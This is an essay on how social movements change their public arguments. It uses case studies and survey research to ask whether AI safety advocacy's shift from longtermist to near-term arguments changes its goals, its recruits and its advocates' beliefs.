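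Whittier found that supporters from both parties could agree on a description she calls "gendered crime". Speakers who used it called for arrests and prosecutions and also made a feminist claim, such as that fear of violence restricts women's lives. Fifty-eight percent of all speakers argued this way at some point, as did 69% of Democratic legislators and 41% of Republicans. Liberals could take it as an argument about equality, and conservatives as one about law and order.

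Speakers argued from inequality without emphasising crime in only six of the 13 hearings in Whittier's sample, and in none after 2000. This may be only weak evidence that the movement was losing its original argument, because the later hearings had just 17 witnesses in total, compared with 113 in the earlier ones.

The movement gained a lot from its new argument. The Act passed with near-unanimous support, as did its renewals in 2000 and 2006. It paid for shelters and other services, as well as police work and training for judges. One activist reported that a specialised unit funded under the Act in Washington, DC, had increased domestic violence prosecutions from fewer than 20 a year to more than 3,000.

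Congress had also placed the Act inside a large crime bill with harsh mandatory sentences. The first two versions of the Act encouraged police forces to adopt mandatory arrest, under which officers called to a domestic assault had to arrest the assailant whatever the victim wanted. Critics objected that the policy took decisions away from victims and drew more men of colour into the criminal justice system. Congress removed the incentive in the 2006 renewal.

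Bumiller's *In an Abusive State* (2008) describes the whole campaign as a feminist cause that the state turned to its own purposes. She argues that the campaign's alliance with the state risked harming poor women and supporting punitive, racially based crime control. Women found it easier to get help if they accepted being treated as victims and described their problems in medical or psychological terms. Public money went to state-sponsored programmes at the expense of independent, movement-run ones. This resembles the third and fourth steps of the road-deaths example, with prosecutors and welfare agencies as the new allies.

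Whittier thinks the activists' own goals changed much less. Their coalition included groups for immigrants, refugees and people in poverty, and most of its feminist members saw violence as a matter of inequality. None of the witnesses from women's movement organisations based their case on crime alone. The coalition also wrote grants for "underserved populations" into the Act, which led to new services for immigrant, deaf and rural women, among others.

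In Whittier's account, Congress did most of the narrowing. Its committees deal with one subject at a time, so protections for immigrant women went to an immigration subcommittee, where Republicans worried about fraud and open borders. Protections for Native American women went to the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs, and later led to a dispute over whether tribal courts could try outsiders. When the Violence Against Women Act came up for renewal in 2011, the parties disagreed over these provisions and over services for LGBT people, though both still agreed that violence against women was a crime.

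Bumiller and Whittier could both be largely right, because Bumiller writes about what the campaign became, while Whittier writes about what the campaigners wanted. What a movement achieves can change even if its members' goals stay the same. But Whittier's evidence about the campaigners' goals is limited, because she had no access to their private conversations. Several of her quotations also come from a symposium celebrating the Act's fifteenth anniversary, where participants had reasons to remember their aims favorably.

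The feminist movement's alliance with the criminal justice system "was not inevitable", according to *The Progressive Love Affair with the Carceral State*, a review of the law professor Aya Gruber's history *The Feminist War on Crime*. Gruber's book describes feminists in every wave of the movement who organised in other ways. The diagnosis left several remedies open, and the one that prevailed suited a Congress already cracking down on crime.

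In June 1945, scientists in Chicago who had worked on the atomic bomb warned the US government in a private memorandum, the Franck Report, that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and damage the prospects for international control of atomic energy. After Hiroshima, many scientists took their case to the public and relied much more on fear. The chemist Harold Urey published a magazine article called "I'm a Frightened Man", and the physicist Philip Morrison described what one bomb would do to Manhattan.

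The scientists got part of what they wanted in August 1946, when Congress put American atomic energy under a civilian commission. International control failed. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, and in 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

The scientists still wanted international control, but their new argument supported other remedies equally well. Someone who believed that a single bomb could destroy Manhattan might want a world authority to control such bombs, or might want the United States to have more of them than anyone else. It is hard to know how much the appeals to fear contributed to the second response, since the Cold War would probably have produced an arms race even if the scientists had kept quiet.

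In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Many journalists and campaigners shortened this to a claim that humanity had twelve years to save the planet. According to the scientists, harm increases with warming both below and above 1.5°C, and they did not identify a point in 2030 when it would suddenly jump.

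The slogan spread as school strikes grew around the world, and in May 2019 the British House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The slogan wasn't the only cause, since Greta Thunberg had begun her strike in August 2018, before the scientists reported.

A deadline favours remedies whose results people can measure in time, and makes slower work look like a distraction. As the date approaches, it could also strengthen the case for drastic measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. If the date passes without a visible collapse, some of the public may conclude that the danger was never real. These worries are reasonable but mostly predictions. The main climate organisations still want lower emissions, as they did before 2018, so their example offers little evidence that a deadline changes a movement's goals. The comparison matters for AI safety because its newer argument also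 depends on a date, and a much less certain one.

Before 2010, diplomats usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence and warhead numbers, which let the nuclear states set the agenda. From 2010, the Red Cross, a group of non-nuclear governments and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) focused more on what an explosion would do to people. Governments held three conferences on these effects in 2013 and 2014, where they heard that no state or relief organisation could adequately help the survivors. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

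Here too, the new diagnosis favoured a particular remedy, a ban like those on landmines and cluster munitions. That is the natural response if the weapons themselves are the problem, whoever owns them. But the campaigners wanted a ban, and their new allies, the non-nuclear governments, could adopt one without the nuclear states' permission.

A sceptic could still call this drift. ICAN began in 2007 by calling for a convention under which the nuclear states would give up their weapons, but none of those states has joined the 2017 treaty, and no warheads have been dismantled under it. However, the campaigners chose the ban openly, to stigmatise the weapons and put pressure on their owners, so the choice was deliberate even if it was a bad one.

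### Did the new argument cause the change?

In all four cases, something other than the argument might explain what happened. Valocchi's 1996 study of the American civil rights movement, which Benford and Snow describe, is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The movement came to present itself mainly in terms of equal rights and integration. Valocchi traced this to internal battles over money and power, rather than to the more obvious explanation that those ideas appealed to Americans more than the alternatives did. It mattered "who controlled important sources of funding", which organisations could win favour with political elites, and which ones those elites repressed.

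If Valocchi is right, the steps in the road-deaths example can happen in reverse order. Backers may first choose among existing diagnoses, and their choice then leads to the movement's new argument. Benford and Snow also cite a history of the American Federation of Labor in which economic and political institutions pushed the federation to widen its appeal. In AI safety, the forecasts and preferences of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, could change what the field works on even if advocates kept the same slogans.

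Framing research is also poorly designed to detect causes. Benford helped create the approach, but by 1997 he thought its users had not shown that frames affect mobilisation at all. They tended to start with a successful campaign, look back at what the activists had said, and conclude that the words had worked. They rarely studied campaigns whose framing failed. Most studied one movement at a time, and many did little more than name new frames, of which Benford lists dozens.

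Studies of agenda drift have a similar selection problem. A movement that changed its argument and ended up in an uncomfortable alliance is a much more attractive subject for a book than one that changed its argument and carried on as before. To estimate how often reframing changes goals, researchers would need a sample of movements that had reframed, chosen without regard to what happened next, and none of the studies described here has one.

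Oliver and Johnston, in *What a Good Idea! Frames and Ideologies in Social Movement Research*, object that many researchers confuse frames with ideologies. They define an ideology as a coherent system of ideas that combines a theory of society with values and views about what ought to change. Their main example is abortion in the United States, where opponents renamed themselves "pro-life", partly to reach people who did not share their religious beliefs, and supporters of legal abortion became "pro-choice". Each side then borrowed the language of civil rights, one for the fetus and the other for the woman. Both sides used the same frame, but they still wanted opposite laws and neither changed its basic goal.

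Oliver and Johnston also complain that framing research treats political ideas as a kind of marketing and neglects how people reason their way into a worldview or learn it from others. Their distinction between ideologies and frames suggests why a change of wording might have little effect on some AI safety organisations. Longtermism is closer to an ideology, while "global catastrophic risk" is more like a frame. A committed longtermist can adopt the new phrase and go on making the same grants, much as Townsend said his team would still recommend projects that make sense only to a longtermist. People attracted by the phrase itself have less reason to keep the older goals.

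### Do stories about AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

A movement's argument could also change the priorities of people outside it. Critics often claim that talk of existential risk diverts attention from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) set out to test at least part of this claim by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

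Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, which were all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks or all about its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content and not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

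The existential-risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines were also a distraction, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes in those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
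| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall of 0.42 came very close to significance, and it is the best evidence for distraction in the three studies. But it did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and designed partly to check the earlier results. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about catastrophe.

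The experiments therefore count against a strong version of the distraction claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. They are less informative about small or slow effects. Participants read a handful of headlines once, while newspaper readers may see such stories for years. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a legislature with limited time for AI has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare the longtermist argument with the near-term one, so their results do not show which is more distracting.

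Müller and Spielkamp make the opposite argument about institutions in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people. They accept that AI poses long-term risks, but argue that present harms will always come second in longtermist arithmetic. If an official multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, the result will outweigh any violation of people's rights today. They add that this reasoning suits technology companies, which can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for harms their products already cause.

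Their evidence is about money and access. They say that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its technology policy fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about catastrophe had resources and influence, but not that anyone working on present harms lost out, which depends on what the funder and the senator would otherwise have done. A foundation set up to prevent catastrophes might never have paid for audits of welfare algorithms.

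*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly divides the distraction claim into three questions about each supposed effect of existential-risk talk: whether the effect is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. One supposed effect is the surge of hype and investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which in turn made more people worry about existential risk.

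Neither side has good evidence on what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Müller and Spielkamp's argument is also somewhat weaker against the newer case for AI safety, which doesn't rely on future lives. But a 10% chance of losing everyone now alive would still outweigh most present harms in any calculation that simply adds up lives. Someone who thinks rights should not be traded off in this way will object to both the older and the newer case.

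### When drift is likely

With so few cases, we can only hypothesize about the conditions under which a movement's goals drift. The most plausible hypothesis is that drift is more likely when the movement needs help from a powerful institution that already has its own preferred remedy. For American prosecutors that remedy was prosecution, and a Congress that was cracking down on crime readily funded more of it. AI safety advocates who turn to national security officials may be in a similar position. Those officials are used to secrecy, export controls and staying ahead of rivals. They may accept that AI could kill millions of people and conclude that their own country has to build it first.

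That risk is greater if the public argument describes the danger and leaves the remedy open, as the atomic scientists' descriptions of ruined cities did. Campaigners for the nuclear ban presented the danger and the remedy together, so an audience that accepted their account of the danger already had a ban in mind. "AI could kill everyone you know" is an effective way to get attention, but it could lead to a treaty, a licensing system, a military programme or a pause. Advocates who want a particular one of these have to argue for it separately.

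Goals are also easier to lose if nobody with power depends on them. The coalition behind the Violence Against Women Act included organised groups of immigrant women, who kept returning to Congress for stronger protections and won some. Future generations can't join a coalition, so if advocates stop mentioning them in public, any project that mainly benefits them will survive only as long as some staff and funders still privately believe in it.

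The number of funders also affects whether a movement's goals change, though the effect could go either way. A movement with one dominant funder can keep an unpopular goal for as long as that funder wants to pay for it, but can lose the goal quickly if the funder reconsiders. Raising money from many sources makes a movement less vulnerable to one funder's change of mind, but gives it more people to please.

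Drift in a movement's goals is hard to recognise while it is happening, because each step usually makes sense on its own. Open quarrels among members may expose it. Before changing its public argument, a group could also write down which projects it expects to keep and what new evidence would make it drop them. If it later dropped one without such evidence, it would have reason to suspect that it had been swayed by its allies, its funders or its own slogans.

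## Does a different argument bring in different people?

New supporters can change a movement's goals, so it matters whether the near-term argument attracts people whom the longtermist one did not. The public likes some descriptions of the work much better than others, but people often join movements because somebody they know asks them to, and some work out what they believe only after joining.

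### Zabel's case for stating the danger first

Zabel thought many of her colleagues had come to AI safety through effective altruism, which interested them because they cared about others and liked reasoning with numbers. There they came across arguments about the far future and dangerous technologies, and only then decided to work on AI. This route had brought in plenty of talented people, but she worried that it lost others along the way. Some people find effective altruism too utilitarian or too philosophical, and longtermism is more abstract still. She mainly had in mind people who agree with these ideas but then do something else that excites them more, rather than people who reject them.

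She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had entered the field, and then hearing the arguments that AI might soon cause a catastrophe. They would want other people to help, she argued, and would try to convince them that the danger was large and close. She doubted that they would teach those people a moral philosophy first, because that plan would seem overcomplicated. She proposed telling people that they and their loved ones might die because a small group of people is being reckless with technology, and that it is good and noble to try to stop this.

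Zabel also gave reasons to distrust her colleagues' preference for the old route. They had taken it themselves, so they could easily imagine others taking it. It attracted people like them, whose company they enjoyed. Those who had done well in effective altruism by being good at philosophy might be reluctant to adopt a less philosophical message. She pointed out that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare, and expected the same to be possible in AI.

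Her own experience partly contradicted her view. In 2022 she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had joined because of the message about existential risk alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had come from effective altruism, even allowing for how much recruiting had gone on there. But it's hard to know how much to allow for that, because if nearly all recruiters lead with effective altruism, nearly all recruits will come through it, no matter how well another message might have worked.

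Zabel conceded other drawbacks. Effective altruism has success stories about helping the global poor, which make existential risk seem less strange to a newcomer. And people who join only to prevent a catastrophe may later disagree with effective altruists about priorities. She imagined a case in which the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than keeping AI under control, and the two goals conflicted. An effective altruist would then have a reason to switch goals, but somebody who had joined to protect their family probably wouldn't. She accepted that such recruits were less helpful from an effective altruist's point of view, other things being equal, but did not think this outweighed the benefits of reaching them.

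Vanessa, the AI safety researcher who later disagreed with Barnes, gave a sharper example in a comment on Zabel's memo. She would consider a disaster that killed 99.99% of people about as bad as extinction, because she, her children and everyone she knew would still die. A longtermist would consider it far less bad, since the 800,000 or so survivors might rebuild. Vanessa and the longtermist can work together on preventing an AI takeover, but they would disagree about whether to spend money on making such disasters rarer or on making them survivable.

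Arepo, another commenter, thought the difference could mislead recruits. Someone who joins because a recruiter said their family might die could be surprised to find the movement uninterested in nuclear war, or in pandemics that kill "only" 90% of people. Both sides also appealed to honesty. Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement when she already expected them to end up somewhere more specific. A commenter called JBentham worried, as Barnes later did, about persuading people with reasons other than one's own main ones.

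Some critics worried more about losing flexibility. Jelle Donders argued that someone committed to finding the most important problem will work on existential risk for as long as it is that problem, whereas someone committed to existential risk may have no way of noticing when another problem becomes more important. Another commenter, OllieBase, suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had settled on a simple pitch about good charities and stopped explaining the principles behind it, they might have taken much longer to notice AI.

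Nick Laing predicted that the direct message would fail even to recruit people. He expected lots of people to agree that extinction would be bad, but very few to devote their lives to preventing it without a deeper philosophy to sustain them. He suggested that someone start a group without drawing on effective altruists and see what happened.

### What the public likes

In 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot surveys, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, about how to describe effective altruism and its causes. In one, about 1,200 British adults rated how much they liked several ideas, each presented with a name and a short description, on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". The researchers also estimated how often a person would rate AI safety above each of the other ideas.

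| Idea | Average rating (1–7) | People expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Longtermism scored much lower than the rest, though its average was still above the neutral point of 4. The British respondents were mildly in favour of it.

Longtermism's name was only partly to blame for its unpopularity. In another of the surveys, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,100 American adults, split into three groups, to rate nine ideas. One group saw only the names, another only descriptions, and the third both. Longtermism did poorly in every group. It was somewhat less unpopular with younger people, the usual targets of recruitment, but still did worse than the other ideas.

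This is fairly good evidence that "longtermism" is a bad label for a public campaign, but weaker evidence about the underlying arguments. The description of longtermism was an abstract moral claim about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. People may have preferred the more specific description. Neither description mentioned the main point of the newer argument, that a catastrophe might come soon or kill the reader.

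The remaining survey, by Rethink Priorities, came a little closer to testing that. It showed about 1,400 Americans either a moderate or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. For AI, the moderate version described making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one added a warning that AI could threaten humanity with extinction. Controversial versions generally did worse, but the gap varied a lot between causes. For pandemics, mentioning the possible destruction of humanity seemed to make no difference, perhaps because COVID-19 had got people used to such warnings. A visible disaster may therefore make talk of extinction less likely to put people off.

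Global catastrophic risk reduction, a broad concept, did about as well as AI safety and pandemic preparedness, so the researchers corrected an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that said people generally preferred specific causes to broad concepts. Global catastrophic risk reduction also came top when Rethink Priorities asked the British sample what they would most like to learn about. Pandemic preparedness did relatively poorly on that question, although people liked it. The gap between liking a cause and changing career for it could be much larger than the gap between liking it and wanting to learn about it.

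Advocates' intuitions about wording also seem unreliable. Users of the prediction site Manifold bet on six of the comparisons and got four wrong. For example, they expected effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction. Small changes in wording can have noticeable effects. Moss (2025), in *Framing EA*, reported that taglines about "doing the most good" won more support and interest from 1,006 Americans than otherwise identical ones about "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book. In the comments, David Manheim worried about choosing messages for quick approval when lasting engagement mattered more. Moss agreed that both mattered but saw no general reason to expect them to conflict, since a tagline mainly affects whether a visitor reads further.

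### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make Americans do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 people 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set.

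The jobs theme did best on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Its highest ranking was among 18- to 24-year-olds, who put it fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In a footnote, they suggest that people already in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. If they are right, Zabel's message has the same weakness she saw in the old one, because even though it requires no philosophy, it appeals to people with the same unusual temperament as those already in the field.

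But the data don't fully support this explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that most people refuse to think about loss of control. They may worry about it and still see less reason to write to a politician about it.

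The test also forces people to rank the messages, so one theme has to come last even if every message works. And an average can hide the small group of strong supporters a recruiter most needs to find. Suppose that 2% of people find a warning about extinction overwhelmingly important and the other 98% find it ridiculous. The warning would come last in a test like this one, but it might be the best message for a research field that needs a few thousand committed people. A campaign that needs millions of signatures should avoid it.

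Of the researchers, Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk, Jai Bhambra for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They hope that concern about everyday harms will also create political demand for measures against the larger dangers. The risk of this strategy, called frame extension, is that people who join because they are worried about jobs will want the movement to work on jobs. Job loss was the winning theme, but it has a weakness as a way to mobilise people. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

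### Who asked you?

Choosing a message on a screen takes much less commitment than joining a movement. A few sociologists have tracked how people go on to join, mostly in movements unrelated to AI.

De Vydt and Ketelaars (2020), in *Linking consensus to action*, studied a demonstration against the Belgian government in March 2016. Heart over Hard, the coalition that organised it, gave them the email addresses of people who had signed its founding declaration. Before the march, the researchers asked these sympathisers what the problem was, who was to blame, what should be done and who should do it. They counted how many of the answers matched points in the coalition's platform, and after the march they asked the sympathisers whether they had gone. They had full answers from 2,646 people.

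Sympathisers who agreed with the organisers were more likely to march, but not by much. With other factors held constant, a sympathiser who repeated none of the organisers' points had a 34% chance of planning to march, compared with 50% for one who repeated five or more. The chances of actually marching were 28% and 37%. Being asked by someone, such as a friend or colleague, was by far the best predictor. When De Vydt and Ketelaars removed it from their model of people's intentions, the model lost about twelve times as much explanatory power as when they removed agreement. Among people with the same intentions, those who had been asked were also more likely to turn up, while agreement made no further difference.

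Some of the causation may be reversed, since people tend to invite friends who they think will say yes. Everyone in the sample had already signed the declaration, so the study can't measure how much the argument helped turn bystanders into sympathisers. De Vydt and Ketelaars expect the argument to matter more at that stage, which is also the stage Zabel was writing about.

People who turn up to a protest often have their own reasons. Ketelaars, Walgrave and Wouters, in *Protesters On Message*, compared the views of about 4,000 protesters with the official platforms of the 29 demonstrations they attended in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. The average protester made four points about the issue, and only two of these matched the organisers'. Members of the organising groups were no closer to the official message than other protesters.

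Two features of the demonstrations made a larger difference. Protesters at events run by formal, centralised organisations made nearly twice as many of the organisers' points as protesters at events run by looser groups. When an issue was already getting a lot of attention from politicians, protesters made about 20% fewer of the organisers' points and about 30% more of their own. Ketelaars and colleagues think this is because people hear so many other accounts of a prominent issue. AI has been a prominent issue since ChatGPT's release. A recruit in 2026 has probably heard about lost jobs, chatbots and Chinese competition before reading anything from an AI safety group, so the group's choice of argument may affect their reasons for joining less than it would have in 2015.

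The sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life histories of 82 American anti-abortion activists. According to *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of Munson's book, only 13% had approached an organisation on their own initiative because of strong moral convictions. About half had been ambivalent about abortion, or even in favour of legal abortion, before they took part. One woman first went to a legislative hearing because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which recommends Munson's work to climate campaigners, reports that 23% were pro-choice and 20% undecided when they attended their first event.

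Strong beliefs were also far too common to explain who became active. Munson notes in a Lehigh University article that tens of millions of devout and politically conservative Americans never protest against abortion. People who did protest had usually met an activist at a turning point in their lives. Many changed their minds about abortion after they joined, and one in five found their faith during or after recruitment.

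These are people's recollections, and converts may exaggerate how much their views changed. Interviews with activists also leave out anyone who went to one meeting with a friend, disliked what they heard and never came back. Even so, Munson's findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people hear an argument, accept it and then look for a group. They suggest that an argument may matter more in what a group teaches its members than in how it advertises. An AI safety organisation could advertise with the danger to people alive now and still produce longtermists, if its staff and reading groups kept teaching longtermism to newcomers. It could also stop producing longtermists by changing what it teaches, even if its advertising stayed the same.

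In AI safety, unlike in the anti-abortion movement, much of the work is skilled and paid, so it is harder to end up in a research post by chance than at a hearing. But some people join student groups or courses by chance and later apply for research posts.

### Do people who come for another reason stay?

Laing's prediction that frightened recruits wouldn't last is hard to test directly. Vegetarians offer a rough comparison, because some give up meat for the sake of animals and others for their own health. Wanting to be healthy is a self-interested motive, like wanting to survive the next decade, and animal advocates have long wondered whether to appeal to health.

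Hoffman, Stallings and colleagues (2013) surveyed American vegetarians online for *Differences between health and ethical vegetarians*. The 234 who had started for ethical reasons had been vegetarian for ten years on average, and the 58 who had started for their health for about six. The survey included only people who were still vegetarian, so it can't establish that ethical recruits last longer. The health group may simply have started more recently. Hoffman and colleagues also mention a 2010 study that found no difference over three years.

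A much larger survey in 2014 did include people who had given up. Faunalytics, a research organisation that serves animal advocates, found that 84% of Americans who had become vegetarian or vegan later abandoned the diet. Health was the only motive that most of them mentioned. According to Faunalytics' *30 Million U.S. Adults Have Tried Vegetarianism Or Veganism*, 68% of current vegetarians and vegans gave protecting animals as a reason, compared with 27% of former ones. This also suggests that people who join for ethical reasons stay longer, although the current vegetarians and vegans may have started caring about animals only after changing their diet.

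Some evidence suggests that people who become vegetarian for their health can later acquire an ethical reason. In Hoffman and colleagues' survey, 16 of the 58 people who had started for their health now gave an ethical reason as their main one, while only 12 of the 234 who had started for ethical reasons had switched to health.

Faunalytics' *Going Vegan Or Vegetarian* (2021) avoided relying on people's memories by following 222 people in the United States and Canada for six months from around the time they changed their diet. Health was the main motive for 42% of them, animal protection for 20% and the environment for 18%. Their starting motive did not predict how close they came to their goal or whether they gave up the diet. Participants also became less inclined to think that humans are worth more than other animals, especially those who kept to the diet. Six months is short, and about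 a third of the participants left the study early, although they had not differed noticeably from the others at the start.

Faunalytics reconciles the two results by noting that the 2014 survey counted anybody who had ever tried the diet, while the later one attracted people who had already committed to it. Health motives may bring in many people who are only experimenting, without making committed people more likely to quit. If AI safety works similarly, the near-term argument would attract more casual interest and more early departures, but a recruit who had taken a job because of it would be about as likely to stay as a longtermist. This is only suggestive, because a career is much harder to abandon than a diet, but it counts somewhat against the idea that people need the right philosophy from the beginning.

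### Who has entered AI safety?

Direct evidence about the field's recruits is thinner, and most of it predates the change of argument. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* draws on surveys that Open Philanthropy's recruitment and training team ran in 2020 and 2023. Each asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents included employees of AI companies and staff at technical and policy organisations. The essay uses the results to argue that recruitment and training programmes are worth funding. Its conclusion fits the research on protesters, since such programmes introduce newcomers to people who can invite them to further activities.

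The team that ran the surveys also funds these programmes, so it had an interest in the answer. More importantly, most of the respondents must have started before 2023, when people still usually entered the field through longtermism and effective altruism. Their answers can show that this route worked for the people who took it, but not whom it lost, which was Zabel's main concern.

Even the people who came in by the old route were not all enthusiastic longtermists. In 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It also surveyed effective altruists, whom *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism. That description relies mainly on two questions, which asked whether they welcomed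 the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and whether those causes should be its main focus. Somebody could answer no to both and still think that future people matter enormously. But if many effective altruists were already lukewarm, dropping longtermism from the public argument would change the field's membership less than critics of that change fear.

News probably affects recruitment more than slogans do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of experts signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023 and governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are weak evidence about the few people who might change career, but they suggest that a story about one family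 can reach people who were not reached by years of warnings about extinction.

Jobs can also attract people who have no strong view on either argument. Vanessa said she would take on talented people who wanted to work on the problem because "it's math and it's interesting". David Nash, another commenter on Zabel's memo, thought senior professionals were more likely to be interested in AI safety or biosecurity specifically than in existential risk as a category. Coefficient Giving now spends much more on AI, so the field can pay many people who would never have joined because of the philosophy.

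The near-term argument probably has a modest effect on who joins the field overall, and a larger effect on groups whom the old argument put off. A civil servant who would never attend a longtermist retreat might attend a meeting on AI security. The effect could also grow with time. If most recruits join because someone asks them, effective altruists will keep recruiting people much like themselves, whichever argument they make in public. The near-term argument would change the field more once it had brought in enough outsiders who could recruit their own friends and colleagues.

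## What does a public argument do to a movement's own thinking?

A movement's staff hear its public argument more often than anyone else. They write the leaflets, give the talks and answer the objections, sometimes for years, and this may change what they believe. The risk depends partly on how the argument relates to the speaker's own views. For example, three people could each tell an audience that AI may kill them within twenty years, but hold different views about that claim.

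- A safety researcher who was never a longtermist believes it, and it is why she does her job. She is saying what she believes.
- A longtermist believes it too, but cares more about the generations who would never be born. She is stressing one of several reasons she holds.
- A publicist thinks the danger is at least a century away, and says it because it gets attention. He is offering a reason he doesn't hold.

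A longtermist may believe that AI could kill her audience and also suspect, as Barnes did, that someone who ignored future generations would do more good by helping farm animals. If she tells a donor that the danger to living people is reason enough to fund AI safety, she is giving a reason she doesn't accept herself, even though she believes every factual claim she makes.

### Do speakers come to believe what they say?

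In 1978 the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes reported the "saying-is-believing" effect. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), in *Shared Reality*, describe the usual experiment. Participants read about a man called Michael, who seldom changes his mind even when he probably should. The researchers then ask them to describe Michael to someone who, they are told, likes or dislikes him. Participants tend to call him persistent if the listener likes him and stubborn if the listener dislikes him. When they later try to recall the original text, their memories lean the same way. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) reports the same pattern in China, both online and face to face.

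The speaker's motive affects whether slanting a description changes their own memory, though. In a 2008 experiment, Echterhoff and colleagues paid some participants to suit their descriptions to the listener and told others to exaggerate for fun. The paid group slanted their descriptions about twice as much as people given the ordinary instructions, and the exaggerators four times as much, but neither group's memories shifted. German students who described somebody to a Turkish student also slanted the description without misremembering the person. Higgins and colleagues think speakers adopt the slant only when they want to connect with the listener and trust the listener's judgment.

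In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) had speakers address two audiences with opposite opinions. The speakers adjusted their message to each audience, but their memories shifted only towards the opinion of the audience they felt shared their view of the world.

If this carries over to politics, the cynical publicist may be in less danger of fooling himself than the sincere longtermist, who wants her listeners to see the world as she does. An advocate who writes a poster for strangers and then returns to an office full of longtermists should also be fairly safe. But addressing outsiders doesn't always protect the speaker. In experiments published in 2017, the German students' memories shifted as much for Turkish listeners as for German ones when the students actually produced a message, the person they described was Turkish,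 so that the listeners seemed to know better, and three listeners agreed. An AI safety advocate who regularly briefs security officials about security is in much the same position if the officials agree with one another.

Forming a belief about AI is more like judging a policy than remembering a stranger's character. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) measured attitudes to a policy in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Researchers at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people and asked most of them to write arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. The rest wrote about something neutral. Attitudes to the policy improved by an average of 1.00 point among those who had argued for it by choice, compared with 0.47 points in the neutral group, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

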